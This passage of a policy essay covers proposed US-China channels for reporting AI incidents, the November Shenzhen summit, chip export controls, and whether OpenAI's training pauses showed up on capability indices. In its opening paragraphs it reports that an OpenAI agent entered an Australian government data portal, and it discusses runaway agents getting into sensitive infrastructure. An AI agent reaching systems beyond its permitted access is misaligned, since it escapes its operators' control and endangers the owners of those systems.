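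An incident like the one in July shows why the channel could be useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how, if runaway agents got into sensitive infrastructure, either government could assure the other that it was not attacking. The question is realistic, since an OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government data portal. Players in RAND's simulated crises wanted a back channel to Beijing because they faced the same problem.

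Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Before the November meeting, it was still unclear whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, or who would answer the call. Even with an agreed definition, a government that receives a message saying "this was an accident" would have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would send the same message.

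Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

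Cooperation on accidents has not ended the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls and for the first time seriously restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent praised the military agreement in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he also argued that American companies had to keep their lead. He called that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

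The two policies may depend on each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If he is right, a Chinese breakthrough would do the most damage to the talks just when both countries needed them. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China has little reason to accept limits because it is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

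So far, the accidents have led governments to prepare for the next accident, but not to try to slow AI. These preparations could lower the risk of war, because a misunderstanding over runaway agents could start one. But they would not produce the slowdown that the damping argument depends on.

### Whether the pauses show in capability

The best models kept improving at about the usual rate. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (167 in another edition of the index). That is about 15 points per year, close to the trend of about 14 since September 2024, so there was no sign of a slowdown by the time of OpenAI's first pause and the end of its hold on the largest run.

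A visible slowdown in the index would have been surprising. At 14 points per year, a complete two-week stop would set progress back about half a point, and OpenAI's two pauses together would set it back about one, which is no larger than the difference between two editions of the index. New models also arrive irregularly and often raise the top score by several points, so a delay of a few weeks looks the same as an ordinary gap between releases.

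The pauses were also only partial. Research that did not need the paused systems could continue, and a company that cannot use its chips for one kind of training can often use them for another. The index also records the best model from any company, so a pause at OpenAI would not slow it if a competitor released something better.

A public model reflects work that its developer did earlier. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted its largest run, so that run can hardly have contributed much to the model. OpenAI's list of releases shows two launches during the second pause, of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and of GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. A customer who followed only new products would have thought the company was speeding up. Any effect of the pauses on training would appear in models released months later, much as the collapse in reactor orders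 took years to affect the electricity supply.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the first of these later models, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This is OpenAI's own comparison and can't be converted into points on Epoch AI's index, but it does show that progress resumed quickly. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the model that OpenAI had planned to release in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

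Pauses of this length may set companies back further in the future. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model that it rates "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. If such models made progress ten times faster, a two-week pause would set a company back more than five points instead of half a point. That larger loss is over twice the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September, so a company that paused alone for two weeks could fall from first place to a clear second.
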